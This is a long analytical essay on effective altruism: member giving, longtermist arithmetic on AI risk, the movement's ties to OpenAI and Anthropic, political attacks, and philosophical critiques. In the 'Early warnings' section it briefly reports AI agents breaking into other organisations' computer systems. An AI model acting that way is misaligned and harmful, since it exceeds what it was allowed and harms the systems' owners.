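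Members disagreed in *EA sexual harassment and abuse*, a forum discussion of the article. One saw little reason to think the movement was much better or worse than others. Another listed reasons to expect more harassment, including a young and mostly male membership, shared housing, and mixing work with private life. Many technology start-ups have the same features. In a survey published around 2016 of more than 200 senior women in Silicon Valley, 60% reported unwanted sexual advances at some point in their careers, though women with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer.

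It would be useful to ask the same questions of women in the movement and women of similar age in start-ups or graduate schools. Without that comparison, critics cannot show that the movement's ideas made harassment more common, and defenders cannot show that the problem is no worse there than elsewhere. Judging how leaders treated the complaints they received does not require a comparison.

### What members give away

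The evidence of sacrifice is also incomplete but substantial. By 2025, about 10,000 people had pledged through Giving What We Can to donate at least a tenth of their income, ten times as many as in 2015. Some members have given more than money. Alexander Berger, for example, donated a kidney to a stranger in 2011. One statement in Kahane's questionnaire is that we should all feel obliged to do this.

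Most members give much less than a tenth of their income. In the movement's 2019 survey, the median respondent had donated about $700 the year before, roughly 3% of income, and only about a fifth had given 10% or more. Many respondents were students or had just started work, which probably lowers the median. People who give a lot may also have been more likely to fill in the survey, which would raise it. Kahane and colleagues put the median British donation at £168 a year, about 0.6% of a median salary of £27,000. The typical member is generous by comparison, but less so than a reader of the pledge might expect.

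It is hard to tell how many people keep Giving What We Can's pledge, because it is not legally binding and members record their own donations. Someone who records nothing may have stopped giving or just stopped reporting it. The organisation's evaluation of its work from 2020 to 2022 found that fewer people recorded donations as the years passed, but that larger gifts from the others made up for this. It also found that fewer than 1% of donors had given half of the recorded money, so the total is a poor guide to how the ordinary member behaves.

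These donations count against the view that the movement is mainly a cover for self-interest, because a person who only wanted status could get it for less money. They do not show that the same people behave well in other ways. For example, a donor who gives away a tenth of her salary can still overvalue her own time to justify a more expensive flight. Research on moral licensing also gives some reason to watch the people whose generosity is best known.

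The surveys also don't show that the movement made anyone generous, since it may attract people who would have given anyway. The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Half studied the ethics of eating meat and half studied charitable giving. In the first group, the share of campus food purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the second it stayed at 52%. Moral arguments can therefore change what people do, at least for a while and on the subject of the argument.

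## How the movement turned to AI risk and who gained

Effective altruists first became known for funding malaria nets, but in 2025 their largest grant-maker gave more than three times as much to reducing long-term risks, mostly from AI, as to global health. Part of the reason is a calculation that multiplies a small reduction in the risk of human extinction by the number of people who might otherwise never live. Some people who worried about AI early later became very rich from AI companies, so critics suspect that prioritizing AI risk served their own interests.

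### What a billion dollars might prevent

If $1 billion cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save an average of 8,200 of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, at about $122,000 each. GiveWell estimates that malaria nets save a life for about $4,300, so a donor who counts only people alive today should buy nets.

Longtermists think that improving the far future is a key, or even the main, moral priority, so they also count people who do not exist yet. If humanity lasts another million years, with ten billion new people each century, 100 trillion people will be born. Raising the chance that they exist by one in a million would add 100 million lives on average, so if it took $1 billion, each life would cost $10. By this reasoning, the same donor should stop funding bed nets.

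Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the best-known defence of this reasoning in *The case for strong longtermism*. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at no less than 0.1% over the coming century, and assume that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 1 in 100,000, ten times the reduction above. Their arithmetic is correct. If there are 10^14 future people, each $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives.

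| How much $1 billion cuts the risk | Cost per life, counting people alive now | Cost per life, counting 10^14 future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $122,000 | $10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $12,200 | $1 |
| 1 in 2,000 | $240 | 2 cents |

The bottom row starts from a 5% risk, the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers that Greaves and MacAskill cite, and keeps their guess that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes. On these assumptions, AI work beats nets even for a donor who ignores the future. The break-even reduction in risk is about 1 in 35,000 for that donor and about 1 in 430 million for one who counts 10^14 future people. Counting future people therefore changes the ranking only if the true reduction lies between those two figures, as Greaves and MacAskill's estimate does.

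Nobody can measure the true figure. Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and they cite no source for the 1%. Their other examples show why this uncertainty matters. They compare the number of lives $100 would save under a low estimate of the future population with the number under their main estimate of 10^24 people, which allows for the possibility that humans settle other star systems or create conscious machines.

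| Use of $100 | Lives, if 10^14 future people | Lives, if 10^24 future people |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safer | 100 | 1 trillion |

On the low estimate, nets easily beat the asteroid search and narrowly beat pandemic prevention, but AI beats nets by 4,000 to one. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike, whereas the AI figure is one guess multiplied by another. The cause with the least evidence wins by the widest margin, as one would expect from the optimiser's curse. An error of 4,000 times would be enormous in a measurement, but it is not so unlikely in a guess about a technology that did not exist when the two philosophers wrote. Their figure also assumes that the spending makes AI safer. If it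 made AI more dangerous, a larger future population would increase the harm.

Holden Karnofsky, who later made AI one of Open Philanthropy's main causes, was sceptical of the large numbers at first. In a recorded discussion, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky's *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), he called them "complete guesswork and speculation". He also doubted that bringing a person into existence is as good as saving one. Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that the two are not equal but thought the difference was less than tenfold. A tenfold difference would only raise the cost per life from $10 to $100. For someone who sees no value in creating people, the middle column of the first table applies.

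Even that person might care about some AI catastrophes. In several of the scenarios that worry Greaves and MacAskill, humanity's successors are numerous but live badly under a machine or dictator that nobody can remove. Preventing that would improve the lives of people who were going to exist anyway.

The philosopher David Thorstad has found a tension in the argument, because a dangerous world probably has a short future. If the risk of extinction were 10% in every century, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average, and the future would hold about 10^11 people, not 10^14. Cutting this century's risk by one in a million would then save a life for about $10,000, more than twice the cost of saving one with nets. Longtermists usually reply that the danger is temporary and that humanity will be much safer if it survives the next century or so. This may be true, but it is another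 guess, and a donor who distrusts tiny chances of vast value already had reason to hesitate.

### The grant to OpenAI

Karnofsky's worry about catastrophes did not depend on there being 10^14 future people. In 2014 he argued that anything that knocked civilisation off its path of growing prosperity was about as frightening as extinction, since nobody knows whether it would recover. By 2016 he thought there was at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution had, and Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority when almost no other large donor was interested.

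In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) lists this grant first among examples of the movement's spending on AI. Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to matter more than the money, because a board seat would let Karnofsky influence how OpenAI handled safety. It also disclosed that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

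The disclosure was honest, and OpenAI was then a non-profit without shares, so nobody involved could profit directly from the grant. The grant still fits the complaint about concentration, because a handful of friends and relatives were on both sides of a $30 million decision, and most of the outsiders who learned of the ties did so after it was made.

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019. In late 2020 and early 2021 the Amodeis and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic, because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Karnofsky then gave up his seat on OpenAI's board, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it.

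On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Two of the four, Toner and Effective Ventures trustee Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism. Nearly all the company's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board.

There is little evidence that effective altruism caused the dismissal, though many commentators blamed it. The other two directors, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, had no comparable ties to the movement, and the dismissal needed their votes. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman withheld information from the board. Open Philanthropy had paid for a say in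 how the company was run, and the clearest lesson is that this gave it little influence once employees had a great deal of money at stake. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

### Anthropic and its founders' fortunes

Anthropic's early money came largely from people close to the movement. Jaan Tallinn, who had also lent money to Alameda, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried invested $500 million in 2022. Moskovitz has since reportedly moved his shares into a non-profit vehicle.

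Staff moved towards AI, as the money had. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, and kept helping to direct Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk until 2024. He disclosed the marriage, but his household stood to gain if Anthropic prospered. He has since joined the company. Carlsmith (2025) describes a similar move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had led the team that studied how much weight the grant-maker should give to AI, and left in October 2025 to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

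Anthropic's leaders now distance themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei has said she doesn't "identify with that terminology". But the founders took up the movement's question long before they had money to give away. Dario Amodei was helping Karnofsky correct charity estimates in 2011. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, remembers driving to an event with Dario when they were doctoral students and discussing which charitable causes could do the most good, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

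When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, investors valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion. Pollard values the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity at $112 billion, based on the price at which the company first sold its shares. That would leave the seven founders with about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation, into a public benefit fund.

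The promise is large but not binding. Sataua (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, that Anthropic described the pledge as voluntary and revocable in the documents it filed before the sale. The founders' whole stake was then worth about $99 billion. Its value will change with the share price, as will the value of the company's offer to match employees' gifts by up to three to one, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so nobody will be able to compare what was given with what was promised for some time.

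In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objects that Anthropic now employs many new millionaires and billionaires who are effective altruists or curious about the movement. Torres calls the company basically an effective altruist organisation and expects the flotation to send it billions. A more specific worry is that safety researchers may come to depend on donations from Anthropic shareholders while judging Anthropic's products. Similarly, before FTX collapsed, people who wanted jobs in the movement avoided crossing Bankman-Fried.

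The timing supports the founders' sincerity, because people looking for an excuse to make money had easier ones available than AI risk. Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and others were arguing about AI risk by 2014, when hardly anyone expected to get rich from it. According to Greaves and MacAskill, Open Philanthropy was still the only major foundation focused on the issue in 2020, and it spent less than $30 million a year.

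Someone who believes AI is dangerous could campaign for regulation, do research at a university or refuse to build the technology. Some instead started a company that builds it, reasoning that a careful developer at the front would be better than a careless one. That choice made the founders billionaires, so it deserves more suspicion than the worry that preceded it. MacAskill made a similar argument when he said that a wheat speculator who turned down the job would be replaced. The argument may be sound, but the people best placed to act on it also profit from it.

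### Whether the movement funds itself

In Jacobin, Jacob Davis makes a different accusation, that the movement has become a way of supporting a small and privileged community built around the tech industry. Of the $840 million in grants Coefficient Giving made in 2025, he counts about $490 million (58%) for long-term and existential risk and about $150 million (18%) for global health and development.

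These figures seem to contradict Zachary Robinson's remark to the news agency AFP, carried by eNCA, that global health gets "much more money than AI", but the two men are counting different things. Davis covers one funder in one year, and relies on a public database whose total is at least $160 million less than the sum Coefficient Giving said it directed. His larger category also includes pandemics, though he says AI safety takes most of it. Robinson gave no figures and was talking about the whole movement over many years.

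GiveWell granted $418 million in 2025, and about 16% of the money it raised that year came from Coefficient Giving. Without that share, which would otherwise be counted twice, GiveWell's grants add about $350 million to Davis's $150 million for global health. The total of about $500 million is almost the same as the $490 million for long-term risk. This rough comparison leaves out other donors to both causes.

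Robinson's "much more" therefore does not seem to have been true in 2025, though it was probably true of the previous decade, when spending on AI was small. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment to GiveWell may shift the balance back. Davis is right about the direction of the movement's largest funder, but his figures don't cover the movement's total giving and leave out most of what it spends on malaria.

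The totals by cause also can't show whether the movement is funding itself. Any charity that funds research pays researchers, and the people who know most about a neglected problem are often those who worried about it first. It would help to know how many grants went to people with personal ties to the grant-makers, and how many of those grants an outsider reviewed. Davis points to the many conferences, think tanks and fellowships on AI safety, which are the kind of spending most likely to benefit insiders.

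*Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) lists projects that plainly benefit people outside the movement. Coefficient Giving was an early backer of campaigns to build more housing in American cities. The movement has also funded the final trial of a cheap malaria vaccine and work to remove lead from paint and spices. Olvera, a sympathetic insider, adds that AI safety now has its own training programmes and that many people enter it with no interest in effective altruism. If so, some of the $490 million supports a field that now extends beyond the movement, though the movement's funders still choose who gets the money.

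Davis has a stronger argument about the movement's own standards. Coefficient Giving looks for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, and he doubts that AI safety is still neglected or tractable. He cites Anthropic's valuation as proof that the field is not neglected, but that confuses money for building AI with money for making it safe, and Anthropic's investors are mostly funding the building. Still, Greaves and MacAskill called neglect crucial to their case, and said they weren't sure the argument would hold if the world spent a tenth of its income on such work. The world spends far less than that, but Coefficient Giving alone now spends many times what it did in 2020, and each extra million probably achieves less, so their estimate needs updating before anyone uses it to justify more grants.

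### Early warnings and a resignation

Effective altruists' best defence is that they worried about AI before most people did. Singer points out that they warned a decade ago that AI might not do what its makers wanted, and that in 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since called for slower development. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

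The break-ins confirm that AI systems can act against people's wishes, but hacking a company is far short of killing everyone. The poll is weaker evidence, because the movement's campaigning may have helped spread the fear. Still, people who dismissed the whole subject as science fiction in 2016 were wrong, and the movement deserves credit for funding research on it when few others would.

Some members have also risked or given up money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares.

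Jacob Coxon's case is better known but less clear. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing in a post that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 115 million people viewed the post. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his, so he gave up shares he had not yet earned. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but feared competition would force it to.

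The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks most reporters missed the real story. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he writes that Coxon had ties to the movement before he worked on large AI models, including a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022. His figure comes from a research group's reading of the foundation's filings, and he concedes that the records no longer seem to be public.

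If Goertzel is right, Coxon had worried about AI for years before he left a valuable job over it, which makes him a better example of a sincere believer than of a neutral engineer alarmed by his work. Critics can't easily use his case to show that the movement's concern about AI is a cover for greed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. Both men apparently believed that the danger was real, but they disagreed about whether working at the company reduced it.

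### Whether safety work sped up the race

The most serious charge against the movement's AI work is that it brought the danger closer. Davis argues that much technical safety research also makes AI more capable. His examples include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.

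Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues published an influential version of this method in 2017, partly as a way to get AI systems to do what people want. Developers later used it to turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that answer questions, which helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. That success attracted a great deal of investment and new competitors. Christiano replied in 2023 that companies would soon have found similar methods anyway, and that holding them back could have led to a more sudden jump in AI capabilities later. He is probably right that others would have found them, since the method is fairly simple, but nobody knows how many months or years the 2017 paper saved them.

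The companies are harder to defend than the research. Open Philanthropy's grant gave OpenAI money and a respectable partner early on, and people worried about AI safety then founded Anthropic, its strongest competitor. Each company can now point to the other as a reason not to slow down. Coxon told Mills that people at Anthropic "sometimes" seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped to justify pushing ahead.

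Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands this year to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, as Scharpf notes, while OpenAI signed an agreement. The existence of a company willing to lose a government customer over such limits may have changed what buyers and regulators expect. Without Anthropic, the AI race might have been slower, or it might have had a less careful leader.

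This uncertainty lowers the expected benefit of giving. Suppose a donor thinks that $1 billion of safety work has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 1 in 100,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is then 1 in 500,000, and if the chances are even, it is zero. If acceleration does more damage than good safety work prevents, the donor needs odds better than 50% to justify giving. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $1 per life does not hold for a donor who doubts whether the work helps at all, however many future people there may be.

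### The campaign from Washington

In September 2026 the Trump administration made effective altruism a political target. Just after several AI company leaders called for slower AI development, Donald Trump dismissed the danger of AI as a hoax. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Its under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology "pretty dystopian", and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy.

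A memo then circulated in the White House. Its author accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". AFP called it a White House memo, but Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it was written by a Trump political adviser who does not work there. The adviser named Dario Amodei as one of the movement's builders and listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds among its concerns, but did not tie Amodei to those concerns. One official told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president.

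Much of this campaign is an attempt to embarrass an opponent. Forlini reads it as a way to discredit public worry about AI before it turns into law, and notes that officials fear a slowdown would hurt the stock market. The administration had fallen out with Anthropic over military use before the campaign began. Such motives are a good reason to check an accusation, though they don't make it false.

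Four of the campaign's claims deserve an answer. One is that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States. That is a real drawback if China does not slow down too, and supporters of a pause need a plan for it. Altman and the other company leaders who want a slower pace have a stake in the answer, but so do Sacks, who invests in technology, and Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips.

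The memo's complaint about foreigners is half right. Effective altruists do count a Nigerian child's life as equal to an American's, but they spend more abroad because a dollar saves more lives there, not because they value citizens less. The common view that a government owes its own citizens more than strangers is a weak objection to private donors spending their own money. The complaint about hypothetical people is fairer, because on Greaves and MacAskill's figures nearly all the value of preventing a catastrophe lies in people who don't yet exist. But it doesn't apply to the whole movement, which also spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on people who would otherwise die within a few years.

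The remaining claim is that effective altruists built the network that warns about AI. They did fund much of it, and readers of a report on AI risk have reason to ask who paid for it. But that funding does not make the warnings false, just as funding from cancer charities did not make research on the dangers of smoking false. Some critics outside Trump's circle also reject the warnings, including a Democratic donor with an investment in an AI company, who told Curi and Caputo that what the movement says about AI safety is "bullshit".

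## What calculation leaves out of moral choice

Some philosophers would object to how effective altruists make decisions even if every one of them were honest, frugal and free of any stake in an AI company. These critics think people who choose by adding up results overlook who does the act, whom that person loves, and whether the results can be added up at all. Several of their arguments are older than the movement and do not depend on anything Sam Bankman-Fried did.

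### George and Jim

Bernard Williams gave the two best-known cases in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism and Williams attacks it.

George has a new doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the post will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably advance the research faster than George would.

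Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he finds soldiers about to shoot twenty local people, chosen at random, to discourage protest. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If he accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The prisoners beg him to accept.

A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and would find both answers obvious. Williams thought the answer was wrong in George's case and probably right in Jim's, though not obviously right. He objected most to how utilitarians reach these answers. They hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so Jim must weigh Pedro's plan just as he would weigh an approaching flood. Williams replied that Jim's refusal would give Pedro an opportunity to shoot but would not make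 him do it.

Williams thought that utilitarians could not make sense of integrity, by which he meant acting from one's deepest convictions, such as a commitment to a cause, a career or another person. A utilitarian has to treat George's opposition to these weapons as one satisfaction among many, and expect him to drop it whenever other people's plans mean that acting on it would no longer do the most good. Williams called this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

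Utilitarians can answer that George's misery counts too, but Williams thought this would hardly help. If taking the job is right, then George's guilt is a mistake by utilitarian standards, and a consistent utilitarian should give mistaken feelings little or no weight. Otherwise the discomfort of a bigoted majority could justify driving out a harmless minority. Jim's feelings would in any case count for almost nothing against nineteen lives. But to Jim, his horror is more than an unpleasant sensation, because it is part of how he recognises that killing is wrong.

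In *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, Nikhil Venkatesh defends utilitarianism against Williams. He has argued that people depend on one another so much that several attractive moral principles besides the utilitarian one require them to treat their own projects as dispensable. A novelist whose neighbour's house is on fire has to stop writing, whatever theory he holds. That is a good reply when the need is urgent and rare. It is a weaker defence of a theory on which there is always such an emergency, since the novelist would then never write.

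Effective altruists can agree with Williams about George, because the movement's definition now rules out violating moral constraints, and 80,000 Hours advises against seriously harmful jobs. But some in the movement still reason like the older chemist. Anthropic's founders also thought that a careful person should do dangerous work before a careless one did. A member who accepts that argument every time lets other people's plans determine what he does with his life, which is what Williams feared.

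### One thought too many

In an essay reprinted in *Moral Luck* (1981), Williams imagined a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of them his wife. A moral theorist might justify saving her on the grounds that everyone does better when people look after their own families. Williams said that a man who needed this justification would have "one thought too many". His wife might hope that he saved her because she was his wife, without first checking that morality permitted it.

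This objection is aimed at more than utilitarianism. Stuart Hampshire, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, described much of it as an attack on Kant's idea that morality makes the same demands on everyone, whatever their circumstances. Railton's Juan, who visits his wife without calculating, comes closer to satisfying Williams, though Railton's standard would still count some of those visits as wrong.

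In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), a review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan used this argument against effective altruism. Suppose you could spend a few hours either comforting a bereaved friend or earning money for an effective charity. A strict maximiser would earn the money, while a more moderate effective altruist would let you stay as long as you did enough good elsewhere. Srinivasan thinks you should stay simply because your friend is in distress, and that both views miss this.

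MacAskill describes visiting a hospital in Addis Ababa for women with fistula, an injury from childbirth. He hugged some of the patients but decided not to give to the charity that supported them. He reasoned that he had met these women by chance, and that favoring them would be unfair to people he could have helped more. Srinivasan answers that we also meet our friends and lovers by chance, and those ties still matter. She adds that it is just as unfair for these women to have a condition that costs too much to be "worth" treating.

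Srinivasan is right about the friend, but her case is weaker for donations to strangers. People with money to give mostly meet people who live near them, so if everyone gave only where they had a personal tie, a sick child in northern Nigeria would have almost no claim on anyone who could pay. An effective altruist can also comfort a friend for the reason Srinivasan gives and use calculation only for the tenth of her income she has set aside for strangers. Srinivasan replies that in that case the movement merely asks people to help others more effectively, which every decent person already accepts. Although most people may accept this, few choose their charities that way.

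Peter Singer's pond argument depends on a similar step away from the people in front of us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* cites it as a classic move from a particular duty to rescue the child drowning here and now to a general duty to rescue every dying child anywhere. Williams doubted that people need a general duty before they can have a particular one. Someone can therefore feel bound to wade into the pond without owing the same to everyone else, but would still need some other reason to think that distant children matter less.

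### When goods share no scale

MacAskill's book compared very different benefits using the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. Drugs for a 40-year-old AIDS patient raise her quality of life from 0.5 to 0.9 for five years and give her five more years at 0.9, which comes to 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 QALYs. Curing a blind 20-year-old raises his quality of life from 0.4 to 1 for 50 years, or 30 QALYs. On this scale the cure does more than four times as much good.

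The scores depend on whom researchers ask. Srinivasan notes that dialysis patients rate their own lives at 0.56, while people who do not need dialysis estimate that life on it would rate 0.39. A year of freedom from dialysis is therefore worth 0.44 or 0.61, depending on whose rating is used. The patients may know their condition better, or they may have forgotten how much better life was without it.

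Some philosophers think better measurement would not solve the problem. Martha Nussbaum, who draws on Aristotle and Greek tragedy, argues that health, friendship and political freedom are different in kind, so more of one does not make up for losing another. *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000) separates the question of which option is best from the question of whether any option is free of serious wrong. A family may need a child's wages so badly that keeping her out of school is the better choice. Someone who only compares the wages with the lessons will stop there, without seeing that the family should never have had to choose and looking for a way to change the choice. Nussbaum points to the Indian state of Kerala, which offered flexible school hours and a midday meal.

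Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be "on a par", meaning comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. Suppose a donor compares a programme that restores sight to 100 people with one that teaches 1,000 girls to read, and judges neither better. If they were exactly equal, restoring sight to 101 people would be better than teaching the girls. But the donor may still judge neither better, so the original programmes were not equal. Others think that one programme is better and the donor does not know which, or that the word "better" is vague.

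If Chang is right, sometimes no single option does the most good. A donor could still reject any option that is clearly worse than another. Restoring sight to 100 people is better than restoring it to ten, and probably also better than teaching ten girls to read. But when the remaining options are on a par, more research won't settle the choice, and the donor has to decide what she cares about.

GiveWell uses moral weights to compare saving lives with raising incomes. In its Nigerian example, malaria nets score higher than cash transfers even when the only benefit counted for nets is preventing children's deaths. The weight on each death could fall from 116 to about 19 before the two scored equally, so people who could never agree on an exact weight can still agree that nets do more good.

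The exact weights matter more when the choice is closer. Saving two young children scores 232, while saving three older people, at 73 each, scores 219. Someone who thought a child's death was only 1.4 times as bad as an older person's would save the three. GiveWell also commissioned a survey in Ghana and Kenya that asked people to choose between saving lives and giving families cash, and a substantial minority chose saving lives however large the cash sum. They refused to put the two on one scale, and a spreadsheet cannot record that refusal as it stands.

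Moral weights do not resolve Karnofsky's worry about maximising a good that nobody can define, but they make the choice public. A reader who disagrees with a weight of 116 can substitute another number and see what changes. A donor who chooses by instinct also favours some lives over others, but without stating weights that anyone can check.

### Effects nobody can foresee

James Lenman, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), imagined a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman, an ancestor of Hitler. If only results matter, sparing her may have been a terrible act, and we are as ignorant as the bandit about the results of almost everything we do. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare apply the argument to the Holocaust, which also changed who was born later, so a consequentialist could hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. Since we can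 tell that he did, Lenman's argument implies that consequentialism is false.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts much of this. Someone who helps an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and if any of them conceives a child that day, it will probably be a different child, who would not otherwise have existed and nor would its descendants. Such effects spread, although Smart had hoped they would die away like ripples on a pond.

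The unforeseen effects do not cancel out either. Suppose each one adds or removes one unit of good, with equal chances. After 100 effects the total is on average about 8 units from zero, and after a million it is about 800. The average distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. The benefit to the old woman stays the same size, so we can have almost no idea whether helping her will turn out for the best.

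Greaves thinks people can still choose sensibly, because they should compare the expected results of their actions. Helping a woman across the road might lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, but so might leaving her at the kerb, and there is no reason to think either more likely. These possibilities cancel out, which leaves her safe crossing as a reason to help.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of giving equal probabilities to possibilities we know nothing about, which can produce contradictions. If you know only that someone will take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf, you could say the chance that it is red is one half, because it is either red or not red, or one in ten, because there are ten colours. Greaves replies that such puzzles show only that the principle needs limits. Anyone who trusts a coin toss or a medical trial already uses some version of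 it.

Lenman also thought that the remaining reason would be absurdly small, like a general's reason for choosing between two invasion plans when he knows only that one would injure a dog. A reply on the movement's forum, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that a child's life matters just as much however much else is unknown. This is convincing, because the unknown effects make the known one a smaller share of the total but no less valuable to the child.

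The problem is harder when there are real reasons to expect large side effects, good and bad. Greaves's example is malaria nets. Saving children changes the size of the population, both because they may have children themselves and because parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. There are serious arguments that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not mirror images, so the donor cannot just cancel them out.

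Suppose a grant saves one child, and the donor thinks its effects on everyone else could be worth anything from two lives lost to two lives gained, with no reason to settle on one figure in that range. The grant's total value then ranges from one life lost to three gained. If an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every estimate, the donor may either give or not. If an act is permissible only when no alternative is better on any estimate, giving and not giving are both wrong. Greaves thinks neither rule explains why donors feel uneasy, because under each rule the two options have the same standing and the donor could simply pick one. She tentatively prefers the view that there is no settled answer to whether giving is permissible.

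*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between easy and hard cases fails, which would leave effective altruists worse off than she thinks. But anyone who gives consequences some weight has the same problem. In *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals* (2024), Alan Hájek thinks the view that actual results decide what is right has even worse difficulties, which quickly spread to other moral theories. Greaves also points out that people choose careers and have children without knowing how things will turn out, and most are not paralysed by it.

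Cluelessness is also no reason to keep the money, because not giving has unforeseeable effects too. It is better understood as a warning against confidence. Some effective altruists respond by funding work meant to improve the far future, as Greaves and MacAskill later recommended. But moving to AI safety research does not escape the problem, because there are serious reasons to think that it reduces the danger from AI and serious reasons to think that it sped up the race to build it.

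### Institutions and the impartial eye

Srinivasan's other main complaint is political. She argues that MacAskill treats the world as given and asks what one more person with one more pound can do in it, which leaves trade rules, debt, war and exploitation as they are. In her view the movement does not study power "except to better align itself with it". The forum post *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* called her review some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time. Srinivasan set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, when she was halfway through MacAskill's book.

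Alice Crary, in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), illustrates the complaint with Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that rates animal charities by the movement's methods. In 2019 it gave its two highest ratings to nine organisations, at least eight of which worked on farmed animals. Crary counts six that mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming and two that tried to change the system. The evaluator said it had more confidence in its assessments of short-term results. Crary thinks this bias toward what can be measured also disadvantages groups such as animal sanctuaries and campaigners against the spread of factory farms.

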